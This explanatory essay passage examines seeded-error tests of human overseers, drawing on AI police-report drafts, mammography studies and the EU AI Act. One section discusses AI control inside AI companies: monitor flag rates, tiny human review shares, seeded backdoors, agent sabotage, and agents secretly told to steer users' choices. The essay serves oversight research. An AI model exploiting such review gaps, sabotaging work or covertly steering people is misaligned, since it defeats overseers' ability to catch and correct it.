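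The 75% would still need careful interpretation, because an officer may delete a wrong sentence for being too long without noticing that it is wrong. The auditors will also miss some errors, especially about things that nobody mentioned aloud. Listening to 200 recordings is slow, but the police need these recordings anyway, and the audit can correct errors that officers missed in the sample.

Such an audit would test a prediction by prosecutors in King County, Washington, who refuse reports written with AI. Westword quotes them warning that some errors "are so small that they will be missed in review". They also complain that Draft One does not track its own error rate or how many errors officers fixed in earlier drafts.

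A supervisor usually checks the report after the officer, but this may not help much. Adams et al. asked 92 police supervisors to judge 80 reports from a randomised trial, without telling them which ones officers had written with AI. The supervisors could not identify the AI-assisted reports. They rated those reports lower for accuracy and completeness, but approved about 22% of each kind.

The lower accuracy rating is weak evidence that the reports were less accurate. Its p-value was 0.038, and supervisors rated six qualities, which makes it more likely that at least one difference arose by chance. All six ratings favoured the ordinary reports, but a supervisor who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on several qualities. The study also gives no detection rate, because the supervisors rated quality rather than looking for a list of known errors.

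### Human review inside AI companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies use AI agents to write code and run experiments. Other AI systems monitor the agents and pass a few suspicious cases to people. In November 2026 Pistillo and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wrote that people review less than 0.01% of the agents' activity.

Anthropic's own figures, published in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, imply that people review a far smaller share of its agents' transcripts. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, one of the company's monitors flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of these reach a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the monitor flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100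 million a week. People therefore review between one in a million and one in two million. Pistillo and colleagues make the same calculation in a footnote.

These figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and only safety reviews that follow a flag. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists reviews of proposed code changes as a separate safeguard, so people may see more of the agents' work than the figures show.

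Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's published account that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its coding agents' runs went to review. OpenAI and Anthropic may divide an agent's work into pieces of different sizes, so this rate does not show that OpenAI is more careful than Anthropic.

Having people review a tiny share of the work could be enough if the monitors reliably found the 50 worst cases each week. To judge the system, one would need to know how many serious flaws never reach a person and how many reach one but go unnoticed.

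Apollo has already tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors this way, by inserting failures of varying severity into records of real agents' work and counting how many the monitors missed. Pistillo and colleagues write that nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. They quote Anthropic's admission that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review step, and report that OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

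Anthropic has proposed that AI companies publish measures of how well they oversee their agents. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* lists the share of activity that companies monitor, the time they take to review it, and how often they flag an agent's behaviour. None of these is a detection rate, so a company could monitor everything and review every flag within an hour but still miss most sabotage by its agents.

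### Apollo's proposed measures

Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report the share of seeded flaws, such as code changes with hidden backdoors, that get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. Testers would place the flaws across all the agents' activity, including any that the monitors do not cover. The researchers want a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to turn this and their other measures into a reporting standard, with independent examiners to check the results.

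A single figure for the whole system would hide where the flaws get through. Suppose testers plant 200 flaws:

| Stage | Seeded flaws that reach it | Seeded flaws that pass to the next stage or that people catch |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors look for suspicious activity | 200 | 160 flagged |
| An automated filter picks the most serious flags | 160 | 80 sent to people |
| People review the cases | 80 | 60 caught |

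The company would report that 70% of the flaws got through, although its reviewers caught 75% of those they saw. Even if the reviewers caught every flaw they saw, 60% would still get through, so the company would gain more by improving the filter. It should therefore report the result for each stage as well as the total.

The small number of cases that people review also limits the test. If reviewers see 50 cases a week and one in ten is a seed, they see five seeds a week. They would need about 12 weeks to see the 59 seeds that the zero-miss rule requires. Because only 40% of the planted flaws reach a person in this example, the testers would have to plant nearly 150.

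Seeded flaws can test how fast people act as well as whether they notice. In one incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Under a test that scored only detection, this would count as a success regardless of what the agent did in the meantime.

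Reviewers may also perform worse in an emergency than in a quiet week. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags. At 50 a week, reviewers would need almost two years to check them. They would presumably work faster in a crisis, but might then miss more. A company could test this by adding seeded errors to a drill in which hundreds of flags arrive at once.

Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to list the decisions that only people may make, such as approving a large training run or releasing a model. Testers would then give the people responsible for those decisions deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents and report what share of the proposals those people override.

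Measuring how well staff catch flaws in an AI agent's proposals, such as a recommendation to release a model, would be harder than measuring how well they detect a backdoor. A company makes few such decisions, so a year of testing would produce only a handful of results. Staff could judge more proposals in an exercise based on past decisions, but they would know that nothing depended on their answers. Experts may also disagree about whether a proposal is flawed. Leaving a failed safety test out of a recommendation to release a model is a clear error, but there may be no correct answer when an agent recommends one research direction over another.

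Pistillo and colleagues do not pair the override rate with a false-alarm rate, so testers should also include sound proposals and report how often people reject them.

In one experiment, each person's AI agent was secretly told to favour a particular option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. This suggests that people are easy to steer, but the size of the effect depends on how often they would have chosen the same option without the agent.

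### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act lists what the overseers of a high-risk system must be able to do. It does not require anybody to measure how well they do it, but a seeded-error test could provide evidence on most of the list:

| What Article 14 expects of overseers | A possible measurement |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice when it malfunctions | The detection rate for seeded errors |
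| Stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output | The difference in detection when the same errors appear with and without the AI system's recommendation |
| Interpret the output correctly | The share of caught errors that they correct properly |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The share of seeded errors that they stop from taking effect |
| Interrupt the system safely | The time they take to stop it in a drill |

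The duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system. It must build the system so that overseers can do these things "as appropriate and proportionate". Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An organisation might try to meet these duties with a well-designed screen and a training course without finding out how many errors its overseers catch.

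Article 15 of the Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state how accurate the system is and which metrics the provider used. The Act has no equivalent requirement for the person who checks the output, although the accuracy of the final decision depends on both the system and that person.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally requires two people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as facial recognition, before anyone acts on it. Police, border and asylum authorities may be exempt where the law treats this requirement as disproportionate. If each person catches 70% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will catch 91%. But the same lookalikes are likely to fool both people, so the true figure is probably lower, and a test with seeded false matches could measure it.

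These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for many high-risk systems, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, which include deciding who is eligible for public benefits such as housing benefit. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already fall under EU safety laws.

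Technical standards could call for a test even though the Act does not. The European Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the Act's requirements, including human oversight. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations define, assess and document their processes for human oversight, but it sets no detection rate.

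Under British data protection law, if a person merely rubber-stamps a system's output, the decision may count as fully automated, and extra protections then apply. The UK Information Commissioner's guidance on AI and data protection advises organisations to monitor how often reviewers accept or reject the output, and why.

Like the pharmacist's approval rate, an acceptance rate does not show how many errors the reviewers missed. An organisation would need to seed errors or recheck the reviewers' work to find out.

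### Objections to mandatory seeding

If a regulator made seeded-error tests compulsory, organisations would have to spend staff time on them. The housing-benefit office's 200 extra cases would take one caseworker eight days to review. If each seed and its correct twin take six hours to make, check and score, 100 pairs would add 80 days. The total of 88 days is 4% of the working time of a team of ten who each work 220 days a year. This seems reasonable where a mistake could make somebody lose their home, but excessive for software that suggests email subject lines.

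A small organisation would find this much harder, since an office with one caseworker would spend 40% of a working year on the same test. It could use seeds that the software's provider had made for all its customers, much as Axon supplies its planted sentences. The provider would need to make many seeds, because overseers at different offices could warn each other. Small offices could also share the seeds and report a pooled result, which would describe the group and not any one office.

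Staff may also see seeding as an insult or a trap. An experienced detective might dislike having to delete absurd planted errors, such as squirrels, from her reports, and she might trust her managers less if they secretly planted a plausible mistake. Advance notice and a promise not to discipline anyone should reduce the resentment. The promise is harder to keep if a regulator sets a pass mark, because managers whose department fails will want to know who missed the errors.

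Compulsory reporting would also give managers a reason to make the test easy. Airport security had this problem when local staff organised covert tests of their own colleagues. It is safer to let outsiders choose the seeded errors and run the test. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal processes and data so they can verify safety practices and monitor key metrics. These evaluators would be well placed to test the human reviewers too.

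The most serious objection to seeding errors in police reports is that it could corrupt evidence. If the software changed a blue car to a green one and the officer missed it, a false statement could end up in court. The software could correct any missed seeds before submission, since it can already detect whether a planted sentence remains. But the officer might have added her own sentence about the green car, and the software would not remove it.

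Even a perfect correction would not protect the officer's memory. Stanley warns that information people receive after an event can change what they remember about it. An officer who has read about a green car may later testify that she saw one. Defence lawyers would also have good reason to ask for a record of every false detail the police planted. According to EFF, an Axon manager said the company chose not to store original drafts because it did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers.

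Police could avoid these problems by staging incidents, as Arvada did for its demonstration. An actor reports a stolen car, the officer writes the report with Draft One, and testers plant a plausible error in the draft. The officer can check the draft against her own memory, no real suspect is involved, and the report never enters the official records. This costs more than inserting errors into real reports, and officers may recognise the actors. A department could combine a few staged incidents with an audit of saved drafts, which adds no false information.

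For AI companies, the equivalent danger is a planted backdoor that everybody misses and ends up in working software. Testers can prevent this by planting it only in an isolated copy of the code. They should also have somebody on call who can identify a seed at once, because a reviewer who believes she has found sabotage may shut down important work or call in the security team. That person should wait long enough to see how the reviewer responds, but speak up before the response causes serious disruption.

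Reviewers may learn to recognise the seeds, particularly in a small team where a few people see every flagged case. Testers can retire each seed after one use, base new ones on recent incidents, and count the seeds that reviewers recognise, as the Houston laboratory does. Replaying a famous incident unchanged would not work, because the reviewers will have read about it. Even with these precautions, Pistillo and colleagues accept that seeded-flaw tests probably overstate real detection.

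Publishing the results could show attackers what reviewers overlook. Pistillo and colleagues allow for confidential reports to the government. A company could still publish the number of seeded errors, a general description of them, and the detection and false-alarm rates, while keeping the errors themselves secret. Publishing less would leave the public with as little information as it has about classified airport tests.

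The minimum detection rate may be the hardest part of a mandatory scheme to design. A company that chose its own seeded errors could plant ones its overseers would easily catch, then truthfully report that they caught them all. A regulator should therefore start by requiring organisations to disclose how they test their overseers and who writes the seeded errors. It could set a minimum rate for each use once it had enough results from independently written errors to know what careful overseers can achieve.

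## Whether test detection rates predict field performance

A test can rank overseers correctly and still give the wrong detection rate. Suppose three caseworkers catch 90%, 80% and 70% of the errors in a test, but 70%, 60% and 50% of the errors in their ordinary work. Their manager can tell from the test who most needs training, but would estimate that they miss 20% of errors on average when they miss 40%. A test can also give the right average but the wrong order, in which case the manager could estimate how many errors go uncaught but would train the wrong people.

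Most studies that measured people both in tests and at work come from breast screening. Radiologists and other trained readers examine mammograms (breast X-rays) and recall women for further checks. Biopsies and later screenings show who had cancer, so researchers can score the readers. These readers were looking for cancers, not a computer's mistakes, so any gap between performance in tests and at work may differ in size for overseers of AI systems.

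### The same cancers in the clinic and in a test

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without, all under invented names, to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part in a study, but none reported recognising a planted case. The extra cancers raised the prevalence only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a session of about three hours, knowing it was a study.

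| | Clinic (about 1% cancers) | Test session (50% cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases wrongly recalled | 20% | 27% |
| d′ | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| c | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The values of d′ and c are calculated from the two rates above them. The radiologists were more willing to recall women in the test session than in the clinic. Their d′ was also higher in the test, but only one radiologist read each case in the clinic, so that difference could easily be due to chance. The 30% miss rate comes from 15 misses among 50 cancers, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 18% to 45%.

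The 15 missed cancers were visible. In the test session, all six radiologists found the same seven, and each of the other eight was found by at least one radiologist.

Evans and colleagues attribute the extra misses to low prevalence, arguing that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where real patients seemed to depend on them. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, object that the cause is hard to confirm because the settings differed in other ways. An experiment that changed only the prevalence would be impractical. Radiologists would notice at once if even 10% of their patients had cancer, and a laboratory session with 1% cancers would require thousands of healthy mammograms.

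The size of the gap matters more to a tester than its cause. A hospital that relied on the test session would expect to miss 120 of every 1,000 cancers like these, but would miss about 300.

Even the 30% is not the hospital's overall miss rate, because a radiologist on the research team chose the cancers to cover different types and levels of difficulty. Some came from mammograms that had originally passed as normal.

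### Tests that gave lower or similar scores

*The "laboratory" effect* (2008), by David Gur and colleagues, reports the opposite result. In the laboratory, nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had read in the clinic, mixed with others they had not seen. On average, they had performed significantly better in the clinic, and had differed less from one another. Someone judging them by the laboratory results would have underestimated their clinical performance and overestimated the differences between them.

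The radiologists' test and clinical results may differ because they had more help at work. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) point out in *Screening Mammography* that the radiologists had computer-aided diagnosis only for the clinical readings. A test that takes away a tool overseers normally use measures how well they do a different job.

Soh and colleagues kept the test and field conditions more alike. Ten Australian experts each reread 200 cases from their own past work. They tended to catch more cancers in the test than in their original readings, but the difference was not statistically significant.

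The choice of cases may explain this tendency. Each set was meant to contain ten cancers the reader had caught and ten she had missed, so in a complete set her clinical detection rate was 50% by design. Some of those misses were probably lapses she would not repeat. When five other experts read one of the complete sets twice, their median detection rate was 70% both times.

Miglioretti and colleagues tested 83 American radiologists on sets of about 109 mammograms. The radiologists caught 87% of cancers in their own clinics but scored 69% on the test. The test used different mammograms, and its score also covered healthy women whom an expert panel would have recalled. The radiologists who originally read the test mammograms in the clinic had caught 73% to 83% of the cancers, depending on the set, and the test-takers caught 72% to 83%. Harder cases, rather than the test setting, therefore probably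 explain much of the 18-point gap. They can't explain the gap that Evans and colleagues found, because both conditions in that study used the same cases.

Where the test is taken seems to matter little. *Radiologist Self-training* compares 562 readings of Australian test sets, some at workshops and some at the radiologists' workplaces, and reports no significant difference overall. But the radiologists in both places knew they were taking a test.

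### Constant accuracy with a changing detection rate

The main evidence against a prevalence effect in radiology is the large 2003 study that Fleck and Mitroff mentioned. Gur and his colleagues gave 14 readers chest images at five levels of prevalence and found no effect on the area under the ROC curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible criterion. The area is the chance that a reader will find a random abnormal image more suspicious than a random normal one.

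This area measures ability but not readiness to flag, so it can stay constant while the detection rate falls. For example, when the pharmacist became less ready to flag labels, her detection rate fell from 70% to 44%, but she could tell wrong labels from right ones as well as before. The 2003 result therefore does not conflict with the 30% and 12% miss rates.

Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2007), in *The prevalence effect in a laboratory environment*, reanalysed the 2003 data to see whether readers' confidence ratings had changed. According to Miglioretti and colleagues, readers were more confident that an abnormality was present when abnormalities were rarer. Evans and colleagues count this as a criterion shift, but a shift in this direction would make readers flag more images at low prevalence, whereas radiologists in the clinic flagged fewer. The change in confidence looks more like the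 concept change that occurs when people get no feedback. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, the blood-cell study that Caruso and colleagues cite, tested both experts and novices, and the usual low-prevalence effect appeared only with feedback. A laboratory test without feedback may therefore fail to reproduce the effect even if it matches the real job's prevalence.

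Expectations can also change how people work without measurably changing their accuracy. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues had 22 experienced radiologists read the same 30 chest X-rays, 15 of them abnormal. Most were told to expect 9, 15 or 22 abnormal ones. The area under the curve did not differ significantly across these expectations, according to *Radiology*, a news report by Health Imaging. But *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* reports that, in this study and a similar one, radiologists spent an average of 8 to 10 seconds on normal images when they expected the fewest abnormalities and 17 to 18 seconds when they expected the most.

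The d′ measured in a test may also differ from d′ in the field. Kundel's *Disease prevalence and the index of detectability* (2000) surveyed 12 studies of lung-cancer detection, with prevalence from about 0.1% to 48%. d′ fell from 3.9 at low prevalence to 1.4 at high prevalence, so readers appeared much better at detecting cancer when it was rare.

Kundel's proposed explanation is that abnormal images vary more than normal ones in how suspicious they look, which breaks the equal-spread assumption behind d′. If so, a stricter criterion raises a reader's calculated d′ without any change in ability. For example, an overseer who catches 88% of errors with a 30% false-alarm rate has a d′ of 1.70. If she becomes stricter and her false-alarm rate falls to 1%, she might catch only 54% of errors, given the difference in spread that Kundel suggests. Her d′ would still rise to 2.43, so a manager who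 looked only at d′ would think she had improved.

### Whether tests rank people correctly

Test scores usually correlate only weakly with real performance. Across all the test sets that Miglioretti and colleagues used, the correlation between radiologists' detection rates on the test and in the clinic was 0.15 (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.36), where 0 means no relationship and 1 means an identical ranking.

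The correlation seemed to depend on the type of test. It was 0.46 for sets with only 15 cancers, many of them subtle, and close to zero for sets with 30. Easy cancers are of little use for ranking because nearly everybody finds them, but it is less clear why having fewer cancers should help. The researchers compared many subgroups, so the 0.46 needs confirmation.

England's breast-screening programme has a long-running test called PERFORMS, in which readers judge sets of 60 difficult cases, many of them cancers. *The relationship between mammography readers real-life performance and performance in a test-set* compares 452 readers' test scores with their real screening results over three years. It counts only the cases each person read first, because in many centres the second reader can see the first reader's opinion. The correlation was 0.18 for cancer detection, 0.15 for the recall rate,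 and 0.26 for the share of recalled women who had cancer. All three were statistically significant, but a correlation of 0.18 means test scores account for only about 3% of the variation in real cancer detection.

PERFORMS also flags readers whose scores are far below everyone else's. In real screening, the 56 flagged readers found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.9 for the others. Someone who reads 1,500 mammograms a year would find about one fewer cancer a year at the lower rate. The two groups overlapped heavily, with the middle half of the flagged readers finding 6.6 to 8.2 per 1,000 and the middle half of the others finding 6.9 to 8.8. A flag is a good reason to review a reader's work, but it would be unfair to remove her from the job because of it. Nearly a fifth of the readers refused to share their data, and weak readers may have been more likely to refuse.

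Chance keeps these correlations low even when a test is good. Suppose overseers' true detection rates average 85%, with a standard deviation of seven percentage points, and each person's true rate is the same in the test and at work. If each person meets 15 errors in the test and 26 at work, the expected correlation between the two scores is only about 0.44. The 58 radiologists whose detection rates Miglioretti and colleagues could compare with scores on the first four test sets had an average of 26 cancers each in their clinical records. A correlation of 0.46 may therefore be about as high as such a study could find. But a manager has the same noisy scores, so a short test is still a poor way to rank individuals.

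People are also inconsistent within a single setting. Soh and colleagues compared each expert's confidence ratings in the clinic and in the test, using a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and unrelated ratings would score about 0.5. Agreement was 0.72 to 0.73 when experts could see the patient's earlier mammograms and 0.69 when they could not. Experts who took the same test twice scored 0.77, so much of the disagreement between clinic and test was inconsistency that also occurs when the setting stays the same. The lower agreement without earlier mammograms is a reason to give overseers in a test all the documents they would have at work.

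A test may also show who is likely to improve. Qenam, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*, followed 41 Australian readers from two years before their first test to two years after it. Readers who caught more cancers in the test tended to have a larger rise in cancer detection in real screening (a correlation of 0.69), while those who cleared more healthy women tended to have a smaller one (−0.53). The area under the ROC curve, which measures overall ability, was almost unrelated to the change (0.07), so a reader's readiness to flag cases in the test was a better guide to later progress. But readers who improved had started with lower detection rates than those who got worse, so some of the change may have been regression to the mean.

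### Differences between a test and real work

A tester can often predict the direction in which each difference will move the detection rate:

| What differs | Typical situation in real work | Detection rate in real work compared with the test |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Errors are rarer | Usually lower, but possibly higher if overseers get no feedback |
| Awareness | Overseers do not expect a test | Lower |
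| Stakes | A missed error can hurt somebody | Higher, unless overseers fear punishment for failing the test |
| Time pressure | Overseers have less time for each item | Lower |
| Fatigue | Overseers work full shifts | Lower late in the shift, unless the test itself is exhausting |
| Error mix | A larger share of errors is subtle | Lower (higher if more are obvious) |
| Trust | The system has worked well for months | Lower |
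| Information | Overseers have more tools and records | Higher |

The evidence is better for some rows than for others. Laboratories took more care with drug samples when they knew they were being evaluated, but medical reviewers found about as many planted flaws whether or not they knew they were in a study. The evidence on trust comes mainly from people who supervised cars and other automated machinery.

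On fatigue, *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* notes that researchers first saw detection decline in wartime radar operators during half-hour sessions. The decline is steeper when the work is demanding and the signals are faint. Yet the radiologists who read 100 mammograms in three hours missed fewer cancers than in the clinic, so fatigue does not always outweigh the other differences between the test and the clinic.

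Nobody can add these effects together to predict a field detection rate, because they come from studies of different jobs and may interact. For example, overseers who trust the system may be more likely than others to rush when they are short of time.

The gap between test and field can also distort comparisons between people and AI. Researchers now use PERFORMS cases to evaluate AI systems, as in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*. Suppose radiologists miss 12% of cancers in a test session and 30% in the clinic, while an AI system misses 20% in both. The AI would look worse than the radiologists in the test even though it misses fewer cancers in the clinic.

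### Reweighting by error mix

The error mix is the easiest difference to correct. The tester multiplies the detection rate for each type of error by that type's share of the errors in real work, then adds the results:

Field rate = (share of type 1 × rate for type 1) + (share of type 2 × rate for type 2) + …

Suppose overseers catch 95% of obvious errors and 40% of subtle ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, they score 67.5%. If 10% of real errors are obvious and 90% are subtle, their detection rate in the field is 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 40%, or 45.5%. Of every 1,000 real errors, they would miss 545, instead of the 325 expected from the test score.

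Reweighting also makes the result less precise. With 50 seeds of each type, the margin of error is about seven points for the original score but about 12 for the reweighted one, because subtle errors now carry most of the weight but made up only half the seeds. With ten obvious seeds and 90 subtle ones, the reweighted score's margin would be about nine points. A tester who knows the field mix in advance should plant most seeds in the types that most affect the reweighted score.

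The shares are often wrong because people notice more of the obvious errors. In this example, overseers would catch 95 of the 100 obvious errors and 360 of the 900 subtle ones. Obvious errors would then make up 21% of the catches, and reweighting with that figure would give a field rate of about 51% instead of the true 45.5%.

Applying Mills's formula to each type separately corrects the shares if the seeded errors are as hard to catch as natural ones. The 95 obvious errors caught imply a total of 100 (95 / 0.95), and the 360 subtle errors caught imply a total of 900 (360 / 0.4).

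Reweighting cannot correct for a detection rate that changes between the test and the field. If overseers catch 40% of subtle errors when they expect a test but only 25% on an ordinary day, the true field rate is 32%, and the reweighted result of 45.5% is 13.5 points too high. In the study by Evans and colleagues, the mix of cancers was the same in both settings, so reweighting by type would not have reduced the 18-point gap.

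A seeded-error test can't measure the detection rate for a type of error it left out. If 20% of an AI system's real errors are omissions and the tester planted none, the detection rate for the other 80% gives no information about how many omissions overseers would catch. If overseers catch 60% of the other errors, the tester can only report that the overall rate is between 48% (if they catch no omissions) and 68% (if they catch all of them).

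### Checking a test against real work

An organisation can wait until natural errors are discovered and then check whether the overseer approved them. Breast-screening programmes do this with interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. According to *ESR Essentials*, these make up about 15% to 40% of the cancers in a screened population.

A tumour diagnosed later may not have been visible on the earlier mammogram, so reviewers go back to that image before deciding that the reader made a mistake. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* describes a cancer as missed if the earlier image has an obvious finding in the same place that should have led to a recall. It also separates findings the reader never noticed from those the reader noticed but judged harmless. The housing-benefit office could make the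 same distinction, because a caseworker who never opened the lease needs a different remedy from one who read it and misunderstood the rent.

Hindsight can distort these reviews, because a tumour is easier to see when the reviewer knows where it is. Evans and colleagues report that estimates of the miss rate range from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether reviewers knew about the later cancer. To limit this distortion, an organisation should mix the cases with correctly judged ones and not tell reviewers which are which.

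Errors discovered later can show that a test result is too high, but not that it is accurate. Suppose the caseworkers caught 210 natural errors during the eight-week test, and appeals over the next year reveal another 50 that they approved. There were at least 260 errors, so the caseworkers caught at most 81%. A test result of 90% would therefore overstate their detection rate for natural errors. A result of 70% could be right, but so could 50%, because many errors never lead to an appeal. Claimants who are overpaid, for example, have little reason to appeal.

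This method is also slow. *Look how far we have come*, a review of an Australian test programme, notes that clinical audits can take several years to collect enough data to judge a reader. By then, the AI system may have changed several times.

A second reviewer can check a random sample of the overseer's cases without seeing the overseer's decisions. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009), two radiographers and then two radiologists read 106,093 mammograms. At first, the radiologists did not know what the radiographers had recommended.

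The sample should include cases that the overseer returned as well as those she approved. The tester can then take the errors that the second reviewer found and calculate the share that the overseer had also caught. Suppose the housing-benefit office has 2,000 drafts reviewed again, and 80 of them contain errors. The second reviewer finds 64 of these, and the caseworkers had caught 45 of the 64. The estimated detection rate is 45 out of 64, or 70%, plus or minus about 11 percentage points.

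This estimate will be too high if the caseworkers and the second reviewer tend to miss the same errors. Suppose half of the 80 errors are easy and half are hard. The caseworkers catch 95% of the easy errors and 45% of the hard ones, or 70% overall. The second reviewer catches all the easy errors and 60% of the hard ones, or 64 in total. The caseworkers would also have caught about 49 of those 64, so the estimate would be 76% instead of 70%.

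The office can reduce this bias by giving the second reviewer more time and different evidence. For example, she might telephone the landlord to confirm the rent instead of reading the same lease.

**Announced and unannounced seeds.** To measure how much awareness of a test affects the result, the office might tell caseworkers in some weeks that their work contains test cases and say nothing in other weeks. If it assigns the seeds to the weeks at random and keeps the seeding rate constant, any difference beyond chance is probably due to the announcement and not to prevalence or the error mix.

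The office would need about 80 seeded errors in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the mammography study (88% versus 70%). If the difference turns out to be small, the office can rely mainly on announced tests, which are easier to run. If it is large, the office should use the unannounced result to estimate how many errors get through.

Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could make hidden cases a routine part of quality checks. Adding the cases took a lot of improvised work in their study, because each one needed a fictitious patient, a matching history, and a block to keep it out of the official records. A hospital would need to automate most of this work before it could use hidden cases all year.

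Hidden seeds can change how people work. In the second experiment of *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a simulated screening task, adding fake targets made people find more targets but almost tripled their false-alarm rate, to about 20%. A caseworker who knows that seeds may appear at any time could similarly return more drafts. An organisation can test for this by rechecking random samples of real work from months with seeds and months without. If caseworkers catch more natural errors in the months with seeds, the test result applies only while the seeding continues.
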